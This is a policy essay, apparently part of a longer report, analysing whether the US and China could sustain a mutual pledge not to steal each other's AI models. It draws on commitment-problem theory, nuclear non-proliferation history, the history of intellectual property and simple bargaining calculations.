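In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why governments fight when a settlement would spare both sides the losses of war. One of his answers is the commitment problem. Suppose a state is about to become stronger than its neighbour. It would like to promise not to use its new strength to demand more, but once it is stronger, it can make those demands and the neighbour will have to accept them. The neighbour may therefore attack now, while its chances are better. Fear of the terms it will get later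 is reason enough, even if it doesn't doubt the rising state's intentions or expect an attack.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Bargaining breaks down when one side's power grows by more, from one period to the next, than the two sides together gain by agreeing. Suppose war would destroy a share c of what the states are fighting over, and the rising state's chance of winning is about to increase by Δ. If both states are patient enough, the declining state attacks when

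Δ × (1 − c) > c

If war would destroy 20% of what is at stake, the two states can find terms that both prefer to war unless the rival's chance of winning would rise by more than 25 percentage points.

A trailing state that signs a no-theft pledge resembles Fearon's declining state, because it expects the gap to widen. But it has a less drastic alternative than war, which is to refuse to sign and steal what it can while the leader's labs are still vulnerable. By Powell's reasoning, it may well do that if it expects AI to shift power far and fast, however generous the benefits the leader promises for later.

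*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to AI, describes the extreme case. Its author's personal judgement is that a country that builds superintelligence alone is more likely than not to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning that no other country or coalition could punish it for breaking its treaties. A trailing state could worry about this outcome even if it thought it unlikely, because any benefits it was still owed would then depend on the leader's goodwill.

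### A debt and a growing lead

In the earlier game, a much smaller advantage can cause the same trouble. If neither side steals for three periods, the trailing state gives up 9 and the leader avoids losing 16.5. Suppose the leader can't pay yet, because the large profits from AI are still to come, and promises to pay 12 at the end. Both would gain from that exchange.

When the debt falls due, the leader will compare the 12 it owes with what it would lose from renewed theft. If the gap has barely changed and it would lose 20, it will pay. If its lead has grown so much that it would lose only 6, it does better to default. It can then credibly promise at most 6, which is less than the 9 the trailing state gives up, so a trailing state that foresees this won't sign.

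If the leader paid the 12 in advance, the trailing state could take the money and still steal in secret, because copying a model leaves the original in place and is hard to notice.

Some concessions would also tempt the trailing state to ask for more. In Fearon's example, Finland refused in 1939 to hand over some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns feared he would use the stronger position to demand more, and this may have contributed to a war that both sides wanted to avoid. Washington could have the same fear about chips, because more computing power could put China in a position to make larger demands.

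### What the non-nuclear states were promised

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the largest test of offering states benefits to forgo a capability. It allowed the five countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. Every other member promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to accept international inspections.

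The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), sets out what states without nuclear weapons got in return for promising not to acquire them. Article IV gives all members the right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful nuclear energy. Article VI commits all members to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require the negotiations to succeed.

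The nuclear powers largely delivered the peaceful technology. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) counted 31 countries with working nuclear power programmes. But suppliers were much less willing to share the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which can also make material for bombs. In the 1970s the United States stopped or restricted proposed sales of this technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

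Disarmament went more slowly. The number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000 now, but the United States and Russia made most of those cuts in deals with each other, for their own reasons. All five powers still have arsenals. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired in February 2026.

The non-nuclear states had also given up some of their bargaining power. The treaty originally required its members to decide after 25 years whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse if the nuclear powers kept their weapons.

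Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) still hold review conferences, but those of 2015, 2022 and 2026 all ended without an agreed document. In May 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence about Iran never acquiring nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) points out that each of the three conferences deadlocked over a single regional issue, so they are weak evidence that the nuclear bargain has failed. Still, six months later, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) described continuing disputes over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, which cover both sides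 of the bargain.

The treaty has outlasted these disappointments, and only one member, North Korea, has announced its withdrawal. That doesn't prove that the benefits it offered worked, because many members had other reasons to forgo nuclear weapons, such as American protection or the hope that their neighbours would forgo them too. The treaty also required much less of the countries that were behind but close enough to compete. China and France could keep their weapons, yet they didn't join until 1992. In a no-theft pledge, China would again be the close competitor, but this time it would have to give something up.

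### Did nuclear aid encourage weapons programmes?

Researchers disagree about whether peaceful nuclear aid made weapons programmes more or less likely. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) studied more than 2,000 cooperation agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000 and found that countries receiving aid were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying research reactors raised the risk. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (Brown and Kaplow, 2014) examined aid from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that also carries out inspections. According to Miller, the paper found a similar link for help with the nuclear fuel cycle.

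Hymans (2011) argues the opposite, that civil nuclear cooperation may often have held back developing countries' ability to build weapons.

Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek the bomb. Twenty-eight countries built, inherited or began building power reactors and never pursued weapons. Of the 17 countries that pursued weapons between 1954 and 2009, only five had started a power programme first, and only Argentina already had a power reactor running.

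He suggests two reasons. A public nuclear programme attracts foreign spies and inspectors, and it makes sanctions more damaging. Only 12 countries made fuel for the most common type of reactor, so most countries that ran one depended on suppliers who could cut them off. A state that wanted a bomb was often better off working in secret without a power programme. Iraq did this in the 1980s, despite being a member of the treaty. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme there, but by the 1991 Gulf War Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude nuclear capability.

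Fuhrmann and Miller could both be right, because they measured different things. Many of Fuhrmann's agreements passed on skills, which trained scientists keep when an agreement ends, while Miller's power stations need fuel for decades. It is also hard to know how much of Fuhrmann's result comes from countries that sought help because they already wanted a bomb.

This evidence favours backing a no-theft pledge with benefits that the trailing state must keep receiving, such as access to a model through an interface, rather than with training methods or model weights. Beijing's dependence on these benefits would reassure Washington, but Beijing might refuse the deal because of it.

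### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations for an international authority that would control all dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. No country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would stop making them and dispose of its stock only once the controls were working.

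The Soviet Union proposed that states first ban and destroy nuclear weapons and then work out the controls, the reverse of the order in the American plan. In December the UN's Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it went no further.

Either order would have left one side exposed. Under Baruch's order, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and given up its bomb project while the United States still had bombs and could decide to keep them. Under the Soviet order, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. A better sequence probably would not have saved the plan, because Stalin wanted a bomb and his spies were already helping him get one. Still, an American offer to share AI benefits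 only after China had refrained from theft for several years would repeat Baruch's mistake of making the other side go first.

### Small steps

The two governments could exchange concessions in small steps, so neither ever owed the other much. In the debt example, the leader could pay a little over 3 after each period of restraint. If it defaulted, the trailing state would lose one payment instead of 12.

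Powell describes a model by Fearon that helps show when small steps are enough. In it, two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. They never fight as long as each transfer changes their chances in war only slightly, but bargaining can break down if one piece of land, such as a mountain pass, shifts power enough. Rented computing power comes in small amounts, so it suits a step-by-step deal. A frontier model's weights could shift power all at once, as could a sudden breakthrough in the leader's own research.

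*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a far more demanding deal, a halt, but would also build up to it in stages. It acknowledges that the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist.

The United States tried something similar with North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium production, and the United States arranged deliveries of fuel oil and the construction of two power reactors. The reactors fell years behind schedule. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the oil deliveries stopped, and North Korea restarted its plutonium reactor. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Each side could take back most of what it had conceded, which limited its losses, but the deal still collapsed. Small steps also didn't protect either side from cheating it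 couldn't see.

### Escrow

Each government could deposit something valuable with a neutral party, which it would lose if it broke the pledge. Escrow has worked between enemies before. In January 1981 the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. The money was released only after Algeria confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

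Everyone could see whether the hostages had left, but a theft of model weights may stay secret, so the deposit would have to be much larger than the gain from stealing. If a theft is worth $30 billion and the victim has a 20% chance of proving it, the deposit must exceed $150 billion to deter it. Someone would also have to judge disputed accusations, and a government that stood to collect the deposit would have a reason to accuse the other side.

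China would worry about where to deposit the money, because Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022. Depositing model weights instead would avoid that problem but create another place to steal them from.

### Payments that nobody can take back

A leader that expects to pull far ahead could reassure its rival by delivering something it can't take back, such as chips. Fearon sees a precedent in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make compensating gains, which gave them less reason to start a preventive war.

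If the leader delivers the chips up front, the trailing state doesn't have to trust a promise to send them. But the trailing state's own promise not to steal becomes less credible, because the leader can no longer withhold the chips in response to theft. Delivering them in stages helps, but the trailing state must then trust the leader to send the rest.

### Guarantors and reputations

A third country could guarantee the deal if it could hurt whichever side cheated. No country is in that position with both the United States and China. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan control vital parts of the chip supply chain, but they depend too much on American protection for China to trust them to punish the United States.

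Guarantees can also turn out to be weaker than they looked. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022. The United States and Britain sent Ukraine weapons but had never promised to fight for it.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests that the AI itself might help guarantee a country's promise if its developers built it to refuse to help that country disempower others. A rival would have to be sure that the model would refuse and that its owner couldn't retrain it. The essay also suggests that better lie detection could show whether leaders mean to keep the treaties they sign. That would help against a lying leader, but Fearon's problem arises even when everyone is honest, and a new president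 might not share the intentions of the one who took the test.

A record of kept promises would help too, but neither government has a strong one. China's 2015 promise on hacking held for about two years. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Keeping the new agreement on AI incident alerts would show that the two bureaucracies can carry out a deal. But each side gives up little by sending alerts, so doing so reliably would be weak evidence of what either would do if breaking a promise could decide who led in AI.

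## Does a pledge become easier as capabilities converge?

A state with nothing worth stealing has no use for a rule against theft. Once its own companies have secrets, it should begin to want protection for them, and it should give up less by pledging not to steal. If so, China will ask for less in return for signing as it catches up. AI is too new for this to have been tested, but several countries have gone from copying foreign books and inventions to protecting them.

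### How copying countries changed course

Congress passed the first American copyright law in 1790. It protected only citizens and residents, and it expressly allowed Americans to reprint foreign books. Publishers sold cheap editions of Charles Dickens, who complained about the practice on his American tour in 1842. Congress did not protect foreign authors until 1891, and then only if their books were typeset in the United States and their countries offered Americans similar rights.

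In *Does Copyright Piracy Pay?* (2004), the economic historian Zorina Khan found that the United States had gained from a century of copying foreign works, and that its choice of copyright rules depended on how developed it was. By the 1880s, the lack of copyright for foreign works was hurting more Americans. American novelists had to compete with English novels on which publishers owed no royalties. The big publishing houses had informally agreed not to reprint each other's foreign titles, but newer firms ignored the agreement and undercut them.

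Congress dropped most of the discrimination against foreigners in American patent fees earlier, in 1861. Since 1836, an American had paid $30 to apply for a patent, a British subject $500 and any other foreigner $300, so inventors from the leading industrial country paid the most.

Japan and South Korea long granted patents only on the processes for making drugs and chemicals, so a local company could sell a foreign drug if it found another way to produce it. Japan began to patent the products themselves in 1976, when its chemical industry was already one of the world's largest. South Korea followed in 1987, after the Reagan administration opened a trade investigation into its intellectual property laws. Linsu Kim, who studied how Korean industry caught up, concluded in 2003 that strong protection hinders a country that is still learning by imitation and becomes useful once its companies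 can innovate.

The People's Republic of China passed its first patent law in 1984. It added patents on drugs and chemicals in 1993, after the United States threatened tariffs. By 2011 its patent office was receiving more applications than any other. Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou opened specialised intellectual property courts in 2014, and the Supreme People's Court opened a national appeals tribunal in 2019. Subsidies led many Chinese companies to apply for worthless patents, so the number of applications overstates how much China had to protect. Lawsuits are better evidence, because a company rarely pays to sue over a patent it thinks is worthless. In 2016 Huawei sued Samsung in China and California over phone technology.

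### What research across countries found

In *Determinants of Patent Rights* (1997), Ginarte and Park scored the patent laws of 110 countries from 0 to 5 for the years 1960 to 1990. Richer countries had stronger protection, which Ginarte and Park traced to other things that tend to come with wealth, including how much research a country does and how open it is to trade.

Later studies found a U-shaped pattern by fitting curves of the form

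protection = a + b × y + c × y²

where y is the logarithm of income per person. If b is negative and c is positive, protection weakens as a poor country gets richer, is weakest at y = −b/(2c), and then strengthens. Chen and Puttitanun (2005), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation in Developing Countries*, found this pattern in 64 developing countries between 1975 and 2000. Their explanation is that a very poor country can't copy much, so weak laws gain it little. A country with some engineers gains more from copying. When it also has inventors, weak laws begin to hurt its own people.

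We can't use the curve to predict when a state will stop stealing advanced technology. Protection was weakest at a low income that China passed long ago, and American complaints about Chinese theft have continued ever since. The curve also describes laws, which a government may not enforce. Some of the poorest countries had strict patent laws only because they had inherited them from colonial governments.

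The law professor Peter Yu describes a crossover point at which a copying country begins to favour intellectual property protection, but he doesn't expect a large country to reach it everywhere at once. In *International Enclosure, the Regime Complex, and Intellectual Property Schizophrenia* (2007), he argued that a country like China would want strong protection for its most competitive industries and regions and weak protection for the rest. By that reasoning, China could want a pledge for some kinds of AI well before it wanted one for all of them.

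### Pressure or self-interest?

Foreign pressure explains little of the American change, since British authors had lobbied Congress for half a century without success. It explains much more of the change in South Korea and, at first, in China. Yu's *From Pirates to Partners* (2000) describes a cycle that ran through the 1990s. Washington would threaten tariffs, Beijing would threaten its own, and the two would sign an agreement at the last minute. Copying would pick up again once American attention moved elsewhere.

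Pressure mostly explains when these countries changed their laws, while self-interest better explains whether anyone used them. By the 2010s, Chinese companies were bringing most of China's patent cases, usually against each other, without American trade negotiators having to push them. Signing a no-theft pledge is like passing a law, so pressure might be enough to get a signature, but keeping the pledge is more like enforcing a law and would probably depend more on self-interest. China's 2015 promise on hacking was made under threat of sanctions and lasted about two years, which fits this pattern.

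A state that protects patents may still spy. France had granted patents since 1791, yet in the early 1980s its foreign intelligence service set up a unit to spy on American companies, according to Pierre Marion, who ran the service at the time. The United States also stole technology where it was behind. Around 1960, when the Soviet Union led in space, CIA officers secretly took a Soviet Luna spacecraft from a travelling exhibition, photographed its insides overnight and returned it before anyone noticed.

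A state can also protect its secrets without making a pledge. Britain, the first industrial power, barred skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843.

### Signs that China has AI secrets to guard

China has begun to do much the same for AI. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence or core government work. It would also restrict exports of some methods for designing AI chips. Analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) said that China used to depend on imported technology but now also exports its own, so it must keep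 core technology from leaking out. Global Times is a state-run newspaper, so this explanation is probably close to the official one. The history of patents would also lead one to expect this change in China's interests.

Under the draft controls, foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. The controls would not apply to technology already made public through open-source releases or academic papers. AsiaOne reports that the commerce ministry also promised simpler licensing for open-source exports.

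China has also restricted travel. Since 15 September it has been able to bar citizens who break its technology trade rules from leaving the country, according to AFP's *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). Bloomberg reported that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek already faced limits on foreign travel, and that some executives' spouses and children now needed permission too, even for short trips. Officials had become more worried about losing technology and talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI company, for $2 billion, a deal Beijing made Meta undo.

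These measures suggest that China thinks it has AI knowledge worth keeping. But they mainly stop people and companies from willingly taking that knowledge abroad, and a no-theft pledge would not cover such transfers.

There is less evidence that China fears foreign governments will steal its AI. AFP reported that each country had recently accused the other of stealing AI capabilities, but gave no example of a Chinese accusation. In 2022 Chinese investigators accused the NSA of taking more than 140 gigabytes of data from Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research. According to Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown, the authorities told Chinese users in 2026 to uninstall Anthropic's models, saying that flaws let the United States monitor them. That complaint was about surveillance rather than theft. A Chinese accusation that Washington was copying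 model weights would be a much clearer sign that China wanted a pledge's protection.

### Why open weights matter

A state that publishes its best models leaves little for anyone to steal. American companies already use Chinese models legally, including Airbnb, DoorDash, the search company Perplexity and the coding tool Cursor, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). By March, developers had built more than 100,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China. Luong also credits Chinese labs with advances in model design and training that became standard across the industry, so American developers could learn from Chinese methods too.

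Most of these Chinese developers publish their weights but keep their training data secret. Because the weights are already public, an American promise not to steal Chinese AI would be worth little to China. The pledge becomes reciprocal only as Chinese developers stop publishing their weights.

In the earlier game, the trailing state gains 4 from stealing and loses 1 when the leader steals from it, so it needs a payment of 3 to sign. Suppose it stops publishing its best models and its loss from theft rises to 2.5. It would then sign for 1.5, and if the loss reached 4, it would sign without payment. The leader would have more to gain from stealing, so it would value the pledge less. If its gain rose from 0.5 to 1.5, the most it would pay would fall from 5.5 to 4.5. That is still well above the 1.5 the trailing state would need, so a deal would remain possible.

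Closing a model has this effect only if the model is worth stealing. Foreign agencies would want a weak closed model mainly to look for its flaws.

Reports differ on whether Beijing will force its companies to stop publishing weights. MacCarthy wrote in July that China was moving toward requiring its most capable models to be closed. A month later, Webster (2026) argued in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not decided. Open releases have won Chinese developers attention, users and investors, and undercut the prices of American companies. They also suit labs that lack the chips to serve all their users while training new models. Webster thinks the danger of cyberattacks on China might lead Beijing to end open releases, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because Beijing already watches the Chinese internet so closely.

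The October draft fits Webster's account better because it exempts technology that companies have already released openly. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reads the draft as a sign that Beijing can stop open releases, though it isn't doing so now.

Some companies are becoming more cautious anyway. In December DeepSeek published a policy that sorts its unreleased models into three tiers, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. DeepSeek can publish the weights of a model less capable than the strongest open model once it passes a safety assessment. A model that equals or beats the strongest open model needs further analysis and approval from an ethics committee. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will publish it only with written evidence of a sufficient safety margin. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety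 conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) adds that DeepSeek will judge a model separately in each area of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, rather than by its overall ranking.

DeepSeek's rules therefore tighten as it catches up. Their stated purpose is safety, and the company says it remains committed to open weights. But under the rules it keeps the models with the most dangerous abilities closed, and a foreign agency might want to steal them.

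MiniMax, another Chinese developer, released its M4 model in December without some of its capabilities. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026) reports that MiniMax will provide them only to a limited number of approved Chinese research institutions. The company said M4 had found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software and broken some published encryption schemes. If M4 can do this in practice, American agencies would have good reason to want the full version.

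Both decisions are very recent, and either company could reverse them. But they suggest more strongly than the export controls do that China is acquiring the kind of secret a pledge would protect.

As China catches up, Washington may also become keener on rules against theft. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, connects American complaints about distillation with the narrowing gap. She points out that the legal status of distillation is unclear and that American companies have used similar methods on each other, and she warns that talk of security could become a way to keep rivals out. Her argument is fair about distillation but has little bearing on breaking into a lab to copy its weights. It does suggest that if Washington proposed a pledge just as China was drawing level, Beijing might see it as an attempt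 to stop China from catching up.

### Would a wider gap bring China to the table?

Chris McGuire, the defender of chip controls, thinks convergence makes agreement less likely. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he argues that China's leaders worry more about falling further behind than about terrorists getting dangerous models. China is about eight months behind and its leaders believe it can catch up, so they will refuse any limit that might prevent that. He expects them to use safety talks to ask for American technology, as he says they did in 2024.

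McGuire also thinks China distrusts arms control in general. Chinese military strategists have described it as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and have said that Soviet concessions helped weaken the Soviet Union. And China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis, which he thinks persuaded Washington and Moscow to negotiate seriously.

McGuire sees three ways to change China's position. The United States could loosen its export controls, let China catch up and hope that it behaves well. It could wait for an AI disaster frightening enough to change China's mind. Or it could close every loophole in the controls to extend its lead from eight months to 18 or 24. McGuire favours the last option. He argues that China would then see American AI as a serious threat and accept limits on its own AI in return for even modest limits on America's. He thinks China would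 keep the agreement for fear that the United States would use its superior models to detect cheating.

McGuire's argument is about agreements on AI safety, and it is weaker for theft. A wider gap makes each stolen American model more valuable to China, at least while China has the chips to run it, so China would give up more by pledging not to steal. McGuire could answer that the pledge would be part of a larger bargain in which the United States also limited its own AI. That might work, but the American limits would then be the side payment, and the United States would be giving up more than money.

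His claim about detection is also doubtful here, because a copied model can be stored on a computer in China that no American inspector will ever see. Better American models might still help labs find intruders and block distillation.

The past offers only a rough test. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought American technology was at least three years ahead, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). China did not offer to limit its AI then. The longest lag Epoch AI has measured since 2023 is 14 months, and China made no offer then either. But AI was much less capable in those years, and Washington wasn't proposing to limit its own models, so McGuire could reasonably say that nobody has yet tried what he recommends.

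The Cold War history McGuire relies on only partly supports his argument. He notes that the hotline agreement and the partial ban on nuclear tests both came in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States was then far ahead in long-range missiles, so a large gap did not prevent those agreements. But neither required the Soviet Union to stop catching up. The hotline was a communications link, and the test ban let both countries keep testing underground. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a freeze on both sides' long-range nuclear weapons, which was closer to what McGuire wants from China. The Soviet Union refused the freeze, which would have kept it behind.

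Widening the gap could also provoke China. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, warn that if Beijing saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it might rush to build huge data centres, attack the chip supply chain or bring forward plans to invade Taiwan. A state that expected to fall much further behind would also have more reason to doubt that the leader would keep its promises later.

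### The case for bargaining near parity

Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, and Werner forecast the opposite. They expect China to get very powerful AI whatever the United States does, even if its models remain somewhat behind. Chinese engineers are skilled, and Washington can't keep computing power from them forever. Each tenfold increase in computing power also brings a smaller improvement than the last, which makes it hard to hold a lead by spending more. They think export controls delay China, and that Washington should use the delay to negotiate before Beijing puts its full industrial strength into AI.

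The United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control agreements while competing hard for nuclear advantage. The timing of these agreements gives some support to the idea that parity makes agreement easier. Talks on limiting long-range missiles opened in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many land-based ones as the United States, and produced two agreements in 1972. Moscow had refused a freeze when it was behind, but accepted one after it caught up.

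The treaty on medium-range missiles is a closer parallel to the problem of open weights. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that neither country should have any such missiles on land. The Soviet Union had hundreds and the United States had none in place, so Moscow would have given up something for nothing, and it refused. American missiles began arriving in Europe in 1983, and in 1987 the two countries agreed to destroy all of theirs. Like Reagan's first offer, an American promise not to steal Chinese models would give up little today, because most of those models are free to download.

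But part of this history supports McGuire. One of the 1972 agreements restricted missile defences, and many accounts say Moscow was interested in it because it feared the more advanced system that Congress had narrowly approved in 1969. Moscow may also have signed the 1987 treaty under pressure, since it did so only after the American missiles had arrived. If McGuire is right that Chinese strategists regard the Soviet agreements as mistakes, American talk of the Cold War precedent may not reassure them.

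There are only a few such cases, and much else was changing at the time, including Soviet relations with China and the Soviet economy. They suggest that the trailing side resists an agreement that would keep it behind and bargains more readily when each side has something to give up. If the same is true of a no-theft pledge, it should become easier to agree on as capabilities converge.

### When each stolen month counts for more

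Near parity, a single theft could decide who wins. Suppose two states are racing toward a breakthrough, and the leader's chance of getting there first depends on its lead of g months:

chance = 1/(1 + e^(−g/4))

States with equal capabilities each have a 50% chance. The table shows the leader's chance at several capability gaps, and how many percentage points that chance falls when the trailing state steals the leader's AI.

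| Gap in months | Leader's chance of winning | Loss if theft cuts the gap by one month | Loss if theft halves the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 8 | 88% | 2.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 18 | 99% | 0.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 24 | 99.8% | 0.1 points | 4.5 points |

Stealing one month of progress changes the odds about twice as much at a two-month gap as at an eight-month gap. But a two-month gap leaves fewer months to steal, so a theft that halves it changes the odds much less than one that halves an eight-month gap. On these numbers, theft matters most when the gap is around eight or nine months, close to the current gap between the United States and China. Either widening or narrowing the gap would therefore lower the stakes, which gives McGuire some support as well. This result depends on the 4 in the formula, which is only a guess. If it were 8, theft would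 matter most at about 17 months, and McGuire's wider gap would make a pledge harder to get. The formula also ignores uses of a stolen model outside the race, such as hacking.

A pledge between level states would be cheap to sign but could be hard to keep. In the earlier game between equals, where stealing gains a state 2, the pledge holds if the discount factor d is at least 2/3. If a well-timed theft is worth t instead, the condition becomes

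d ≥ t/(1 + t)

For a theft worth 9, d must be at least 0.9. The prospect of a breakthrough lowers d just as the temptation to steal rises. Two evenly matched states would do better to sign a pledge well before either expected a breakthrough, when they could still punish cheating.

### If China led in some fields, or in all of them

The two countries may never be equally capable in every kind of AI. Luong argues that China's cheap open models are spreading through its factories, logistics networks and robots, which produce specialised data that American developers can't easily get. American chip controls do little to prevent this. If Luong is right, China could lead in industrial and robotic AI while the United States still had the best general models.

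A pledge might have the best chance when each country leads in a different field. In the earlier game for general models, mutual theft gives the United States −5.5 per period and China 3. In a second field, where China leads, suppose the United States gains 3 from stealing and loses 1 to Chinese theft, while China gains 0.5 and loses 4.5. Mutual theft in both fields leaves the United States with −3.5 and China with −1, so both prefer a pledge that covers the two fields, and neither has to pay the other. If the victim discovers a theft after one period, the threat of the pledge breaking down deters China from stealing when d is at least 0.82.

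The two countries would have to bargain to reach that pledge. By Yu's reasoning, each would want strict rules for the field it led and loose ones for the other. China might propose to protect factory data and robot designs, and the United States might propose to protect frontier weights. Neither would accept the other's proposal alone, but they could trade one for the other. They would need to define AI secrets broadly enough to cover both, and China would have to believe that American agencies wanted its industrial data enough to steal it.

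If China led in general models too, the two countries would largely swap positions. Beijing would want the pledge, and Washington would want something in return for it. The United States could steal Chinese AI without breaking its own rule on economic spying if officials said that catching up in AI was a matter of national security. China made a similar argument about its economy before 2015.
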